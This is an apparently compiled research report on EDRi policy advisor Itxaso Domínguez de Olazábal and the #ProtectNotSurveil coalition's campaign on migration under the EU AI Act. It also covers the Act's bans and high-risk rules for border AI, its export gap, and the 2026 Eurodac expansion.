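# Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal on the EU AI Act, border technologies and migrant surveillance

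## Her career, her role at EDRi and the coalition's campaign

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of organisations that campaigns on privacy, surveillance and other rights questions in EU technology law. She studied the Middle East before moving into digital policy and holds a doctorate in Arabic and Islamic studies from the Autonomous University of Madrid. At EDRi she works on data protection, online tracking and consumer law. EDRi belongs to #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of digital rights, migrant rights and racial justice groups that opposes harmful uses of AI and surveillance technology on migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, whom it calls "people on the move". The coalition first organised around the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026.

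There is little evidence that the coalition's positions are also hers, although her employer helps to run it. Other people at EDRi handle migration, the campaign on the AI Act was ending by the time her name first appears in EDRi's work, and no remark of hers on border technology has turned up. Her views and the coalition's demands should therefore be treated separately, even where they seem to agree.

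### From Middle East policy to digital rights

Domínguez de Olazábal worked at the European Parliament and the EU Delegation to Egypt. EDRi's *Our Team* lists both posts without dates. In May 2021 she was a coordinator at Fundación Alternativas, a think tank in Madrid. IEMed's *Palestine and the "One-State Solution"* (2021) summarises a webinar she gave in Spanish that month on Palestinian debates about a single state. She described the situation as settler colonialism, meaning a lasting structure in which one community tries to replace another, and compared it with the histories of the United States, Canada and Australia. In January 2022, as the think tank's coordinator for the Middle East and North Africa, she gave closing remarks at the debate announced in Fundación Alternativas' *Another Year without Peace?* (2022). The speakers included a former Israeli foreign minister and a sitting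 member of the Knesset.

Her book *Palestina: Ocupación, colonización, segregación* came out the same year. In it she objects to the word "conflict" because she thinks it implies two equal sides. She also describes a "matrix of control" over Palestinians in the occupied territories, made up of physical barriers such as checkpoints and the West Bank wall, a bureaucracy of permits and expropriations, and military force. This is the closest her known writing comes to the control of people's movement, though it concerns Israeli rule rather than the EU's borders.

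She began working on technology at 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a non-profit that documents violations of Palestinians' digital rights by companies and governments. Tech Policy Press' *Itxaso Domínguez De Olazábal* lists her as 7amleh's EU Advocacy Officer. According to EDRi, her work there covered the effects of EU digital laws outside the Union, the governance of online content, spyware and corporate responsibility. Neither profile gives dates for the job, but she most likely held it between her time at the think tank and EDRi.

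Alongside her advocacy, she teaches international relations and geopolitics at Sciences Po Paris, the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Her research interests include "tech colonialism", the argument that digital technology reproduces colonial relations of extraction and control, and "racial capitalism", the argument that capitalism depends on racial hierarchy. Similar ideas appear in the coalition's statements, which is one reason her academic work and the coalition's work are easy to confuse.

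### Her post at EDRi

EDRi is a network of independent organisations that decide its political positions. Under the rules set out in EDRi's *Our Network*, every member has an equal voice in those positions and a vote in the General Assembly, and a new member needs the recommendation of three existing ones. The Brussels staff follow EU legislation, prepare positions and promote them to lawmakers. They can draw on the membership for specialised subjects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms* names migration, labour, education and policing as fields in which members and partners supply the expertise. A policy advisor who speaks for EDRi therefore presents positions that its members helped shape.

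None of her published biographies gives the date she joined EDRi. The earliest texts on EDRi's page of items tagged with her name, *Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal*, date from spring 2024. One attacks Meta's "Pay or Okay" model, under which users pay a fee or accept tracking, and appeared shortly before the EU's privacy regulators issued their opinion on such models in April 2024. Another is an open letter of 24 April on the reform of ePrivacy law, which covers the confidentiality of communications. By June she was on the programme of a data protection conference in Venice, whose speaker profile, *Itxaso Domínguez*, gives EDRi as her affiliation. Fundación Alternativas still presented her as its coordinator in January 2022, so she joined EDRi between then and spring 2024, probably late in that period if the 7amleh job came first.

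The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, profiled her for its twentieth anniversary. It listed her field as data protection, "commercial and state surveillance" and the role of security forces in content moderation (EDPS, *Itxaso Dominguez*). EDRi's current description leans more towards commercial issues and covers online tracking, digital trade agreements and the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at manipulative design.

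Neither migration nor AI is on that list, and colleagues cover both. Chloé Berthélémy, a senior policy advisor, leads EDRi's work on law enforcement, migration and data protection in those fields. An archived version of EDRi's *Our Team* shows that she already led the law enforcement work in September 2021. Aljosa Ajanovic Andelic covers the effect of technology on the rights of migrants and asylum seekers. Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun covers AI, and Ella Jakubowska, the head of policy, has specific expertise on the AI Act. Colleagues in a small office help one another, so Domínguez de Olazábal may have worked on migration files, but this division of labour is a reason not to presume that she wrote any.

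### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and much less by the technique inside them. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, although several of the bans have exceptions. High-risk systems are allowed under conditions. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery or medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in an annex, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing, and migration, asylum and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, design it for human oversight and check that it complies with the law before putting it on the market. The Act requires little or nothing of most other systems, apart from transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.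 General-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

The Act can classify the same technique differently depending on where it is used. It prohibits software that infers emotions from a face in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and treats it as high-risk in most other settings. A campaign to change the Act was therefore largely about which uses Article 5 should prohibit, which the annex should list as high-risk, and which authorities could avoid the resulting duties.

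The Act also requires public bodies and some private ones to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. This requirement overlaps with Domínguez de Olazábal's own field. *Itxaso Domínguez* lists her as taking part in a two-hour session at the Venice conference in May 2025 on moving from data protection impact assessments to fundamental rights assessments for AI. Three days earlier, she had joined a panel on how AI rules and data protection law fit together. Both sessions were about AI regulation in general, and neither description mentions borders.

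### The campaign on migration

The campaign began before it took the name #ProtectNotSurveil. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander traced it to 2020, when EDRi began to coordinate a broad alliance of civil society groups that wanted to influence the AI Act before the European Commission had proposed it. Chander worked at EDRi during the negotiations and later became director of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. Some of the alliance's groups formed a working group called "AI migration". They built on *Technological Testing Grounds*, a study of border technology by Petra Molnar of the Refugee Law Lab, a research centre in Toronto. They collected cases of harm and worked together to draft amendments and lobby.

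The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. Caterina Rodelli, EU policy analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, recalled that when the group began writing its recommendations at the end of that year, it still met ad hoc, without fixed membership. Two things pushed it to organise. The subject turned out to run through the whole Act, from transparency duties to the role of industry, and could not be dealt with as a single use case. The group also met resistance from people in Brussels, and from some within the digital rights field itself, who held that "migration is not a digital rights issue". Particular people therefore had to argue for EDRi's support for the migration campaign, which did not follow automatically from a general concern with privacy.

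By December 2022 the group had published a joint statement, available in Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, asking the EU to protect everyone from harmful AI regardless of migration status. Access Now, EDRi, the Refugee Law Lab and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) led the statement. According to Access Now, another 163 civil society organisations and 29 individuals supported it. Its demands included bans on certain systems. In a separate text, Access Now urged lawmakers to amend or delete a draft article that exempted the EU's large migration databases.

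The name #ProtectNotSurveil came into use in February 2023, the month the coalition gives as its start in a statement published by EDRi. Chander's date of 2020 refers to the working group, not the named coalition. The timing followed the legislative calendar. Two committees of the European Parliament were then negotiating which systems Article 5 should ban, and Access Now pressed them in *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* to include systems used in migration and at borders.

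Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. Alyna Smith, deputy director of PICUM, later told the European AI & Society Fund she was proud that the position reflected many of the coalition's demands. Much of it was dropped in negotiations with the member states' governments, which ended in a deal that December. Smith called the final text "a disappointment in many ways". When Parliament approved the text in March 2024, the coalition's response, published in EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil*, was subtitled "The EU AI Act fails migrants and people on the move". With the text settled, the coalition asked public bodies to document harms and civil society to contest the further spread of surveillance.

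The interview with the Fund is undated, but the interviewer treats the Migration Pact, the package of EU asylum laws adopted in May 2024, as recent. At the time, four people steered the coalition: Berthélémy for EDRi, Chander for Equinox, Rodelli for Access Now and Smith for PICUM. Its members were three individual researchers (Derya Ozkul, Jan Tobias Muehlberg and Niovi Vavoula) and fourteen organisations: those four groups, the Refugee Law Lab, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, EuroMed Rights, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Network Against Racism, Homo Digitalis, Privacy International and Statewatch.

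Domínguez de Olazábal is not among these names. No source found shows her taking part in the 2021 to 2023 campaign for either EDRi or 7amleh, and for the first part of that period she worked on Middle East policy in Madrid. Her absence from the interview is stronger evidence than her absence from the earlier sources, because by then she worked at EDRi, and Berthélémy held EDRi's seat in the core group.

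### What she signed, what EDRi tagged, what the coalition published

The only direct evidence of her views comes from texts she signed and interviews that quote her. Agenda Pública's *reformas estructurales* (2026), a topic page on a Spanish analysis site, lists a signed article of 2 March 2026 in which she argues that fear of missing out on AI is pushing Brussels to sacrifice fundamental rights. The German news site Netzpolitik lists two articles under her name on its tag page, *Schlagwort*. One covers calls for a ban on spyware after some was found in the European Parliament, and the other covers the Commission's plan to loosen record-keeping duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

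EDRi texts tagged with her name are weaker evidence, because a tag doesn't establish that the argument is hers alone. EDRi lists these texts under two forms of her name. The list headed *Itxaso Domínguez* includes an open letter against reopening the GDPR from 121 organisations, academics, companies and other experts, and another letter that EDRi and Access Now sent with 34 other organisations. Such letters establish what she worked on and what EDRi was willing to endorse, but because their text is negotiated, they are best attributed to EDRi or to the signatories.

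Coalition statements contain nothing about her individually, and EDRi's involvement in them varies by document. A set of advocacy recommendations from October 2025 is based on the coalition's legal and policy positions, but Amnesty International (2025) drafted it with support from AlgorithmWatch, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, EuroMed Rights and Privacy International. EDRi is a member of the coalition but is not listed among the drafters.

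Two searches in Spanish have so far found no remarks by her on migration. The ten English texts on EDRi's two lists deal with GDPR enforcement, ePrivacy, Meta, terrorist content online, data transfers to the United States and digital trade, and none is mainly about border control. She may have discussed migration in a radio interview or panel recording that has not yet been found. The closest link found so far is the Venice programme for 12 June 2024, which lists her as an audience member at a session on the personal data of "moving people, such as migrants, travelers, and patients".

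## What the AI Act bans, permits and leaves out in migration

In December 2022 the groups that later formed #ProtectNotSurveil asked EU lawmakers to ban four uses of AI on people on the move. Lawmakers adopted none of these bans in full. The final Act treats lie detectors, individual risk scores and remote face recognition at borders as high-risk, so authorities may use them if they meet certain duties. It sets almost no rules for migration forecasts, even when authorities use them to stop people from crossing. The coalition's criticism of this outcome is mostly accurate, though it overstates a few of the gaps.

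### The four bans

EDRi's joint statement *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* proposes bans only for uses whose risks "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". The table compares each proposed ban with Article 5 and with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| Ban the groups wanted | Article 5 | Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive analytics to stop border crossings | No ban | Not on the list |
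| Automated risk assessment and profiling | Bans social scoring, and crime predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality traits | High-risk, point 7(b) |
| Lie detectors, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | High-risk, points 7(a), 1(b) and 1(c) |
| Remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities | Bans live use by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions | High-risk, points 1(a) and 7(d) |

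The groups worried about how authorities would use forecasts. If an EU government shared a prediction of "irregular migration" with a neighbouring country, that country's forces could stop people before they reached the EU and asked for asylum. This could lead to refoulement, the return of someone to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. The groups wanted lawmakers to ban forecasts used in this way. They also wanted other migration forecasts classed as high-risk, because a wrong estimate can leave a country unprepared to receive people. Lawmakers adopted neither proposal. Niovi Vavoula, a legal scholar who belongs to the coalition, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) that Parliament tried and failed to put forecasts of migration and border crossings on the high-risk list.

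The groups argued that risk assessment systems judge people on factors outside their control. Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) proposed banning assessments of individuals and classifying other risk assessments as high-risk. The closest provision in the Act is Article 5(1)(d), which bans certain crime predictions but exempts tools that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). Evelien Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024), reads the ban as a limit on border decisions too. Authorities can refuse a visa or entry to someone they consider a threat to public policy or internal security, but on Brouwer's reading they cannot base that refusal on an AI prediction of crime unless the person is already under suspicion.

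The groups called AI lie detectors pseudo-scientific, and the EU's data protection authorities also wanted to ban them. The Act's ban on emotion recognition, reproduced in INNOQ's *Chapter II*, covers only "workplace and education institutions". A border force may therefore use AI to read travellers' emotions if other law permits it, but generally not those of its own staff.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a camera feed with a database. The groups feared that authorities would scan border areas to deter people from seeking asylum. The ban in Article 5 is unlikely to prevent that because, as Fathallah (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, the Act does not count border zones as publicly accessible spaces. Fathallah concludes that the Act permits "unregulated" data capture there, but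 this conclusion goes too far, since point 7(d) makes identification for border control high-risk. Elsewhere, the ban has exceptions for searches for victims and missing people, serious threats, and suspects in certain crimes. Vavoula worries that authorities could stretch these exceptions to justify mass surveillance of migrants, because people who arrive by sea may be trafficking victims or in danger of drowning.

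The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act without changing any of this. It adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI that produces non-consensual intimate imagery and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and leaves the Annex III list of "high-risk" systems as it was. It also postpones the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027, so they do not yet apply.

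### Four cases

The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the European Commission's examples of what the migration part of the list covers. The examples are only guidance, so a court could read the law differently, but they answer most of the questions below.

The Act does not ban a border agency from using AI to forecast how many people will cross a stretch of sea next month, and it does not treat the forecast as high-risk. Point 7(b) concerns the risk that an individual poses, and the Service Desk places tools that anticipate flows outside it as long as nobody is identifiable in the data. The point does apply if the agency uses a pattern, such as overstay rates by route and season, to decide which named travellers to check. The coalition wanted forecasts of arrivals banned if the agency used them to stop people, and subject to high-risk duties otherwise.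 According to Brouwer, the EU border agency Frontex has explored AI forecasts of migration trends, and the EU's asylum agency has applied machine learning to data on conflict and other disruptive events in countries of origin and transit.

A consulate might use a risk score to rank visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay, based on nationality and similar proxies. The Service Desk classes an almost identical example as high-risk. The provider cannot use Article 6(3), which takes some systems out of the high-risk category, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task. The score would be illegal under the Act if it amounted to social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour over time and across contexts and then treating them worse for it. It could also be illegal if it predicted crime in the way Article 5(1)(d) forbids. Whether predicting overstaying counts as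 predicting crime may be unclear, since Vavoula notes that states largely treat breaches of immigration law as criminal offences. The coalition wanted to ban the score outright.

The AI Act allows lie detectors at asylum interviews as a high-risk use under point 7(a) of Annex III, though the coalition wanted them banned. The Service Desk's examples are a credibility indicator for border guards at an airport and voice analysis in visa interviews, and the same reasoning applies to asylum. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview falls outside point 7(a). The listing does not authorise asylum authorities to use lie detectors, because Annex III covers these systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other EU or national law.

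The best-known European attempt is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded pilot in which an animated border guard interviewed travellers before their trip. Software analysed their small facial and body movements and scored how likely they were to be lying. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control* (Rinaldi and Teo, 2025) found that emotion recognition at EU borders had not gone beyond testing. A ban would therefore have removed little that authorities were already using.

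Whether fingerprint matching is high-risk under the AI Act depends on whether it is used to identify someone or to verify a claimed identity. When police stop someone in the street for migration control and search a database to learn who they are, point 7(d) appears to make the system high-risk, although the Service Desk gives no fingerprint example. If an officer only checks that a traveller's fingerprint matches the one stored in their passport, the high-risk duties probably don't apply, because Annex III excludes such one-to-one checks from its biometrics category and excludes the verification of travel documents from point 7(d). A matcher that follows fixed rules may fall outside the Act altogether, since Brouwer reads the Act's definition of AI as covering machine learning but not rule-based software. The coalition wanted mobile fingerprint scanners listed as high-risk, though not banned,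 because police may choose whom to stop by skin colour.

### The gaps the coalition named in March 2024

After Parliament's vote of 13 March 2024, the coalition criticised the Act in a joint statement, EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*. The statement objected that the Act's bans do not extend to migration and that its high-risk list leaves out biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners and forecasting tools. It was right about forecasting tools, but its claim about identification is hard to square with point 7(d), which covers "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons" in migration and border control.

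Point 7(d) also covers much of the border surveillance, such as drones and thermal cameras, that the coalition wanted subject to high-risk duties in 2022. The Service Desk now counts surveillance towers and unmanned platforms as high-risk if they detect people and alert a patrol. Brouwer names other missing tools, including dialect recognition, phone data extraction, and software that matches refugees with host countries. The Service Desk has since narrowed that gap by treating the analysis of speech or phone data as high-risk when it helps an official decide an asylum or visa application. Software that only extracts location data and presents it neutrally may still qualify for the filter.

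The third complaint was that AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, does not have to comply until the end of 2030 if it is in use before 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment does not change the 2030 deadline. The deadline is still an improvement on the original proposal, which the groups had criticised in 2022 as a blanket exemption for these databases. According to Vavoula, Parliament secured the phased deadline.

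The special treatment of the databases is also smaller than it looks, because the European Parliament and Council amendment gives other public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly redesign them sooner. For a system that is not redesigned, the databases get only five extra months. Vavoula worries more specifically about a repository that will compile statistics from several databases, probably with AI. Data protection law does not apply to the repository's data because it is anonymous, and the AI Act may not apply until 2030 either.

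The statement also criticised secrecy. Most providers and public bodies must register high-risk systems in a public EU database, and the coalition wrote that police and migration authorities are exempt. More precisely, Article 49(4) puts their entries in a closed section that only the Commission and national authorities can read, and it does not require some information, such as a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. The people a system affects, their lawyers and journalists therefore cannot see from the database that it exists. The 2026 amendment leaves Article 49 unchanged but reduces what a provider must register after deciding that its system qualifies for the filter, so there will be less information about the systems that avoid the high-risk duties.

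The coalition warned that governments could use national security to exempt "any activity they deem relevant". The exemption in Article 2(3), also unchanged in 2026, is narrower and applies only to systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. A tool that a border force uses for both immigration checks and counter-terrorism should therefore still fall under the Act. The danger is mainly practical, because a government that wrongly invoked national security would also keep the system secret, and few people would be able to object.

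### Exports and the 7amleh paper

The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU and to those who use them there. It does not stop a European company from selling systems abroad that Article 5 bans in the EU, and it does not require exported high-risk systems to meet EU requirements. The coalition raised this in March 2024, and the 2026 amendment did not change it.

The gap is central to Abrougui's *The European Union's AI Act and its Implications for Palestinian Digital Rights*, which 7amleh published in July 2024. The paper draws on desk research, legal analysis and interviews with Domínguez de Olazábal, by then at EDRi, and Meredith Veit of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Abrougui used the interviews to consolidate the findings and recommendations but attributes no sentence to either expert, so the paper shows that 7amleh consulted Domínguez de Olazábal about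 the Act but not what her views were. A footnote credits her with an April 2024 paper for 7amleh on how the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, affects Palestinians, so she had already written about the reach of EU digital law beyond the Union.

Abrougui argues that European companies can sell facial recognition, predictive policing and emotion recognition to Israel without the Act's safeguards. The examples are surveillance cameras that researchers had documented in occupied East Jerusalem, made by the Dutch company TKH Security and the Italian company Videotec. These only partly support the argument. The cameras feed a network that uses facial recognition, but a camera is not necessarily an AI system, so extending the Act to exports might not cover it. Abrougui also acknowledges that it is unclear how far European firms supply AI itself to the Israeli government.

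The paper's section on migration concerns Palestinians who come to Europe. Nearly 11,600 applied for asylum in the EU in 2023, about two-thirds more than the year before. Abrougui fears that automated checks will reproduce false associations between Palestinian advocacy and terrorism, and cites the surgeon Ghassan Abu Sitta, whom Germany barred from the Schengen area until a court overturned the ban. Officials imposed the ban, and the paper does not link it to AI, so the case illustrates a bias that software could learn but is not evidence that any has. The recommendations include assessing the human rights effects of exported AI and requiring migration authorities to disclose whether they feed applicants' social media posts into their systems.

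Two years later, 7amleh's director was still asking for the Act to cover exports. *Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders* (Nashif, 2026) links this gap directly to migration control. In 2023 and 2024, the EU signed agreements with Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia and Lebanon that made aid conditional on help in controlling irregular migration. Transfers of biometric identification systems, traveller screening tools and maritime surveillance followed. The coalition had feared something close to this in 2022, when it described other countries as "gatekeepers of Europe's borders".

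### Bans or safeguards

The coalition's case for bans comes from both joint statements, which do not set it out formally. It amounts to four premises:

1. Some uses of AI do irreversible harm, such as stopping a person before they can claim asylum.
2. The harm comes from what the system is for, so it continues even when the system works well.
3. High-risk duties reduce error, bias and poor documentation but leave the purpose alone.
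4. People on the move can rarely challenge a system, because authorities have far more power than they do and can keep its use secret.

If all four are true, safeguards will not prevent the harm and lawmakers should ban the use.

The argument is strongest for forecasts that help authorities turn people back, since greater accuracy would make that easier. For lie detectors, the better objection is that they do not work. Vavoula, who would have banned all emotion recognition, argues that facial expressions do not reliably reveal emotions and that emotions also differ between cultures. The Act's duties for high-risk systems ought to stop an invalid test from reaching the market, but in migration the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body.

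The argument is weakest for risk scores. The coalition calls them "inherently discriminatory", but consular and border officers already judge who might overstay or pose a threat, and they would still do so if the software were banned. Vavoula, though critical of the Act, accepts that AI could make such decisions more neutral and consistent, but warns that biased design could make them less so.

Supporters of the Act's approach can also point out that its duties for high-risk systems will bind authorities. Besides the general duties on risk management and oversight, Brouwer lists rules on data quality and a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision. Courts can enforce such rights. In a case on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether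 to challenge them. It also ruled out using self-learning systems to set the risk profiles.

The coalition replies that authorities have escaped the most important safeguards. The register is closed, and a check on biometric matches can be waived. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this in migration and policing if it considers the check disproportionate. The Act does not define when the check is disproportionate. The waiver is difficult to defend because a wrong match can lead to detention or deportation.

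Another objection to bans is that the same technology can help people. Forecasts can show where reception places will run short, and AI that spots people in distress at sea can guide rescuers. The coalition's proposal allowed for this by limiting the ban to forecasts that authorities used to prevent migration. But such a ban would be hard to enforce, because the same forecast can go to both officials planning reception centres and officers planning patrols. Classifying all migration forecasts as high-risk, as Parliament proposed, would be easier to apply and would at least require authorities to document what they use.

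Governments also cite security. The EU has largely removed checks at its internal borders, so member states depend on controls at the external border, and EU law allows them to refuse entry to people who pose a threat. These reasons justify some screening, but they do not show that a particular AI tool improves it. Fathallah notes that EU authorities have introduced border systems and later found that they did not perform as expected.

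Scholars outside the coalition have reached similar conclusions. Rinaldi and Teo warn that AI at borders supports a two-tier system in which migrants and refugees have weaker rights than EU citizens. Brouwer, who did not sign the 2022 statement, finds that the Act adds some protection but leaves authorities broad discretion to experiment. Brouwer also stresses that data protection law, the ban on discrimination and the right to go to court still apply to every system the Act allows, including those in the large databases before 2030.

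## Migration databases, techno-solutionism and racialised surveillance

Data protection law gives people limited help when another EU law requires authorities to collect their data, as one does for Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants. Since 12 June 2026, member states have had to take fingerprints and a facial image from everyone Eurodac covers who is six or older. The minimum age used to be fourteen. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition calls this mass surveillance of migrants and warns of racial profiling. Much of what it wrote about data collection is consistent with the law. Its claims about race are harder to test, because Eurodac sorts people by nationality and legal status and does not record race. Domínguez de Olazábal comes closest to the subject in an EDRi blog post about a fictional former asylum seeker.

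### How Eurodac works

Eurodac began operating in January 2003 to help member states work out which of them was responsible for an asylum application, as the think tank EPC (2025) recounts. If someone applied in Germany but Italy had already registered their fingerprints, Germany could ask Italy to take the case.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), one of the laws in the Migration Pact, extended Eurodac's use to controlling irregular immigration and carrying out deportations. Previously, a record contained only fingerprints, the person's sex and administrative details. It now also contains a facial image, names, nationality, date and place of birth and, where available, a scanned identity document.

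| Whose data | How long Eurodac keeps it |
|---|---|
| Asylum applicants | 10 years |
| People caught crossing an external border irregularly | 5 years |
| People brought ashore after a rescue | 5 years |
| People found staying illegally | 5 years |
| People admitted through resettlement or humanitarian schemes | 5 years |
| People refused under the EU scheme on security or similar grounds, or who withdrew from it | 3 years |
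| People with temporary protection, from June 2029 | 1 year, renewed while the protection lasts |

The ten-year retention period for asylum applicants is not new. The period for irregular border crossers has more than tripled from the eighteen months that the law professor Peers (2024) gives for the previous rules. Member states must erase the record of anyone who becomes an EU citizen, but the record of a refugee who has only been granted protection stays in the database.

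An officer who registers an asylum seeker normally has 72 hours to send the data to Eurodac. Eurodac then compares the fingerprints with those from other countries, usually within a day, and a fingerprint expert checks any match "where necessary". A match brings up all the records linked to that person, including any rejected application or security flag. Authorities may add a flag only if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or another serious offence.

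Asylum and immigration authorities see these results but cannot browse other countries' records. Visa officials and the units that vet visa-free travellers can consult Eurodac for their own decisions. Police can search it only in a specific case, to prevent, detect or investigate terrorism or other serious crime, and only if they have reasonable grounds to expect the search to help substantially. A separate authority must approve the request, but in an emergency it can do so afterwards. Europol, the EU's police agency, can search under similar conditions and needs permission from the country that entered the record before processing what it finds. Frontex staff can collect and send biometric data when a member state asks them to.

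The law postpones automatic comparison of facial images in Eurodac until the software is ready. Until then, the image only accompanies a fingerprint match. eu-LISA, the agency that runs Eurodac, announced at the launch that the new system could process facial images. A few days later, eu-LISA (2026) called the launch a "first phase" but did not state whether face matching had begun.

The rules for registering children require trained officials and an accompanying adult. They forbid force but allow "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort, though a frightened six-year-old may not see the difference. The official reasons for registering children this young are to trace relatives and find missing children.

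### What has applied since June 2026

The Pact's rules took effect the same day the new Eurodac started. People who arrive irregularly now go through identity, health and security checks within seven days, and authorities store their biometrics and copies of their travel documents in Eurodac, according to the trade news site Biometric Update.

eu-LISA also switched on a portal that searches several EU databases at once, a shared store of identity data and a shared service for matching biometrics. According to Euro Weekly News' *A major EU border system goes live today* (2026), the aim is to make existing information easier to find and not to create new information about travellers. That is a fair defence of the portal, but it does not apply to Eurodac, which does collect new information.

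Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) reported that Eurodac failed during an update and that, according to the Dutch immigration service, it had not been fully operational before then either. Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* reported that only 11 of the 27 member states had declared themselves ready eleven days before the launch. Slovenia's parliament passed the necessary law after the launch. Poland is using Eurodac but refuses to implement the Pact in full, and its deputy interior minister said it would apply the parts that tighten migration policy.

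Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints, according to its 2025 statistics. About 6.8 million came from applications for international protection and roughly 200,000 from irregular border crossings. Most of the people whose data the police can search are therefore in the database because they asked for protection.

### The coalition's objections

In March 2024 EDRi, Privacy International, Statewatch and other groups urged the European Parliament to reject the Eurodac reform, as Agence Europe reported. Parliament approved it with the rest of the Pact on 10 April. The coalition responded that day with a joint statement, published in Statewatch's *The EU Migration Pact* (2024).

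The coalition's main complaint was that the Pact treats migrants as suspects. It objected to the expansion of Eurodac and to checking new arrivals against Europol and Interpol databases, fearing that these checks could help governments pursue human rights defenders abroad. It expected authorities to search asylum seekers' phones for evidence about their claims and to detain more people in centres modelled on those in Greece, which use cameras, motion sensors and fingerprint-controlled doors. According to the statement, at least 30,000 people would be in border procedures at any one time, probably detained or restricted in their movement.

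The coalition was right about the age limit, the facial images, the ten-year period and the coercion of children. It was less precise about police access, which it wrote would be for "tracking and identity checks purposes". Immigration officers can use Eurodac to identify people without papers, but police searches for law enforcement must concern serious crime. The coalition also overstated how far the AI Act bans lie detectors. Its warnings about AI in screening were predictions. It wrote that the Pact left room for automated decisions about who is vulnerable or a security risk, but did not claim that authorities were already making them.

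A week later EDRi (2024) wrote in its newsletter that the reform would turn Eurodac into "a tool of mass surveillance". It linked the vote to a fine Greece's migration ministry had just received for violating data protection rights with two border management systems, KENTAUROS and HYPERION. The fine is good evidence that migration authorities break data protection law, but it does not show that Eurodac is unlawful, because Eurodac has its own basis in EU legislation.

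No coalition position on the reforms of Europol or Frontex has been found. The April statement mentions Europol only as the operator of databases used in screening and does not mention Frontex. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, did criticise Europol's growing role. In January 2024 he discussed the risks of managing biometric data, including data sent to Europol, and saw "no proof" that the planned measures were justified, according to Biometric Update. On deportation, the coalition called on the EU in June 2025 to withdraw a proposed Return Regulation, according to Access Now's list of its statements. One of the coalition's objections, published by Statewatch, was that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact, which made it hard to judge whether the measures were proportionate.

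### Lina and the enforcement of data protection law

EDRi's *When data never dies* (2025) is about weak enforcement of the GDPR. The byline is EDRi's, but Domínguez de Olazábal's name and job title appear at the bottom, so she probably wrote or helped write it.

Lina is an activist who applied for asylum in Europe years ago. She gave biometric data at the border and personal details to social services, and left traces online. Now she finds her name and picture on far-right forums, where people falsely call her a security threat. Public bodies and companies had kept her data longer than they needed it, shared it and fed it into profiling systems. She asks a company to delete her data, and it refuses. Her complaint stalls because the responsible regulator is in another country, where the company is based, and has a years-long backlog. The same regulator had dismissed an earlier complaint without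 hearing her side.

A note at the end calls the story "a fictional account" that reflects many people's experiences. EDRi names none of them, so Lina is a composite, not a documented case. The example is still useful because it shows how harm can begin long after someone hands over their data. Lina had no reason to object at the border, and by the time she had one, she could not find out who held her data or get it deleted. EDRi used the story to argue for the GDPR Procedural Regulation, then under negotiation, which was meant to speed up cross-border cases.

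Regulators have found some of the failings that the story describes. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026) reports that 32 data protection authorities investigated how organisations handled the right to have data deleted during 2025, and that many found missing or incomplete procedures. The law firm Reed Smith singled out the lack of automatic deletion labels in IT systems. These findings make it plausible that organisations kept Lina's data too long, but not that a border file would end up on a far-right forum. Statewatch lists real cases about migrants, including a British regulator's criticism of the GPS tagging of migrants and a 2024 case on Greek "smart camps". As Statewatch describes them, these cases concern whether the authorities should have collected the data at all.

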